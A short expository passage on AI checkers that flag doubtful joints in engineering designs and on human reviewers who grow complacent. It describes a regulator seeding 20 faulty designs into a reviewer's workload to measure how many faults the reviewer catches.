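For the remaining designs, AI checkers can point reviewers to the joints and assumptions that look most doubtful. But reviewers who see hundreds of sound designs in a row may stop looking closely. A regulator could measure this by secretly adding 20 faulty designs to a reviewer's yearly workload and removing them before anyone builds them. If the reviewer caught only 12, two in five such faults would be getting through, and the regulator could reduce the workload until the reviewer caught more.
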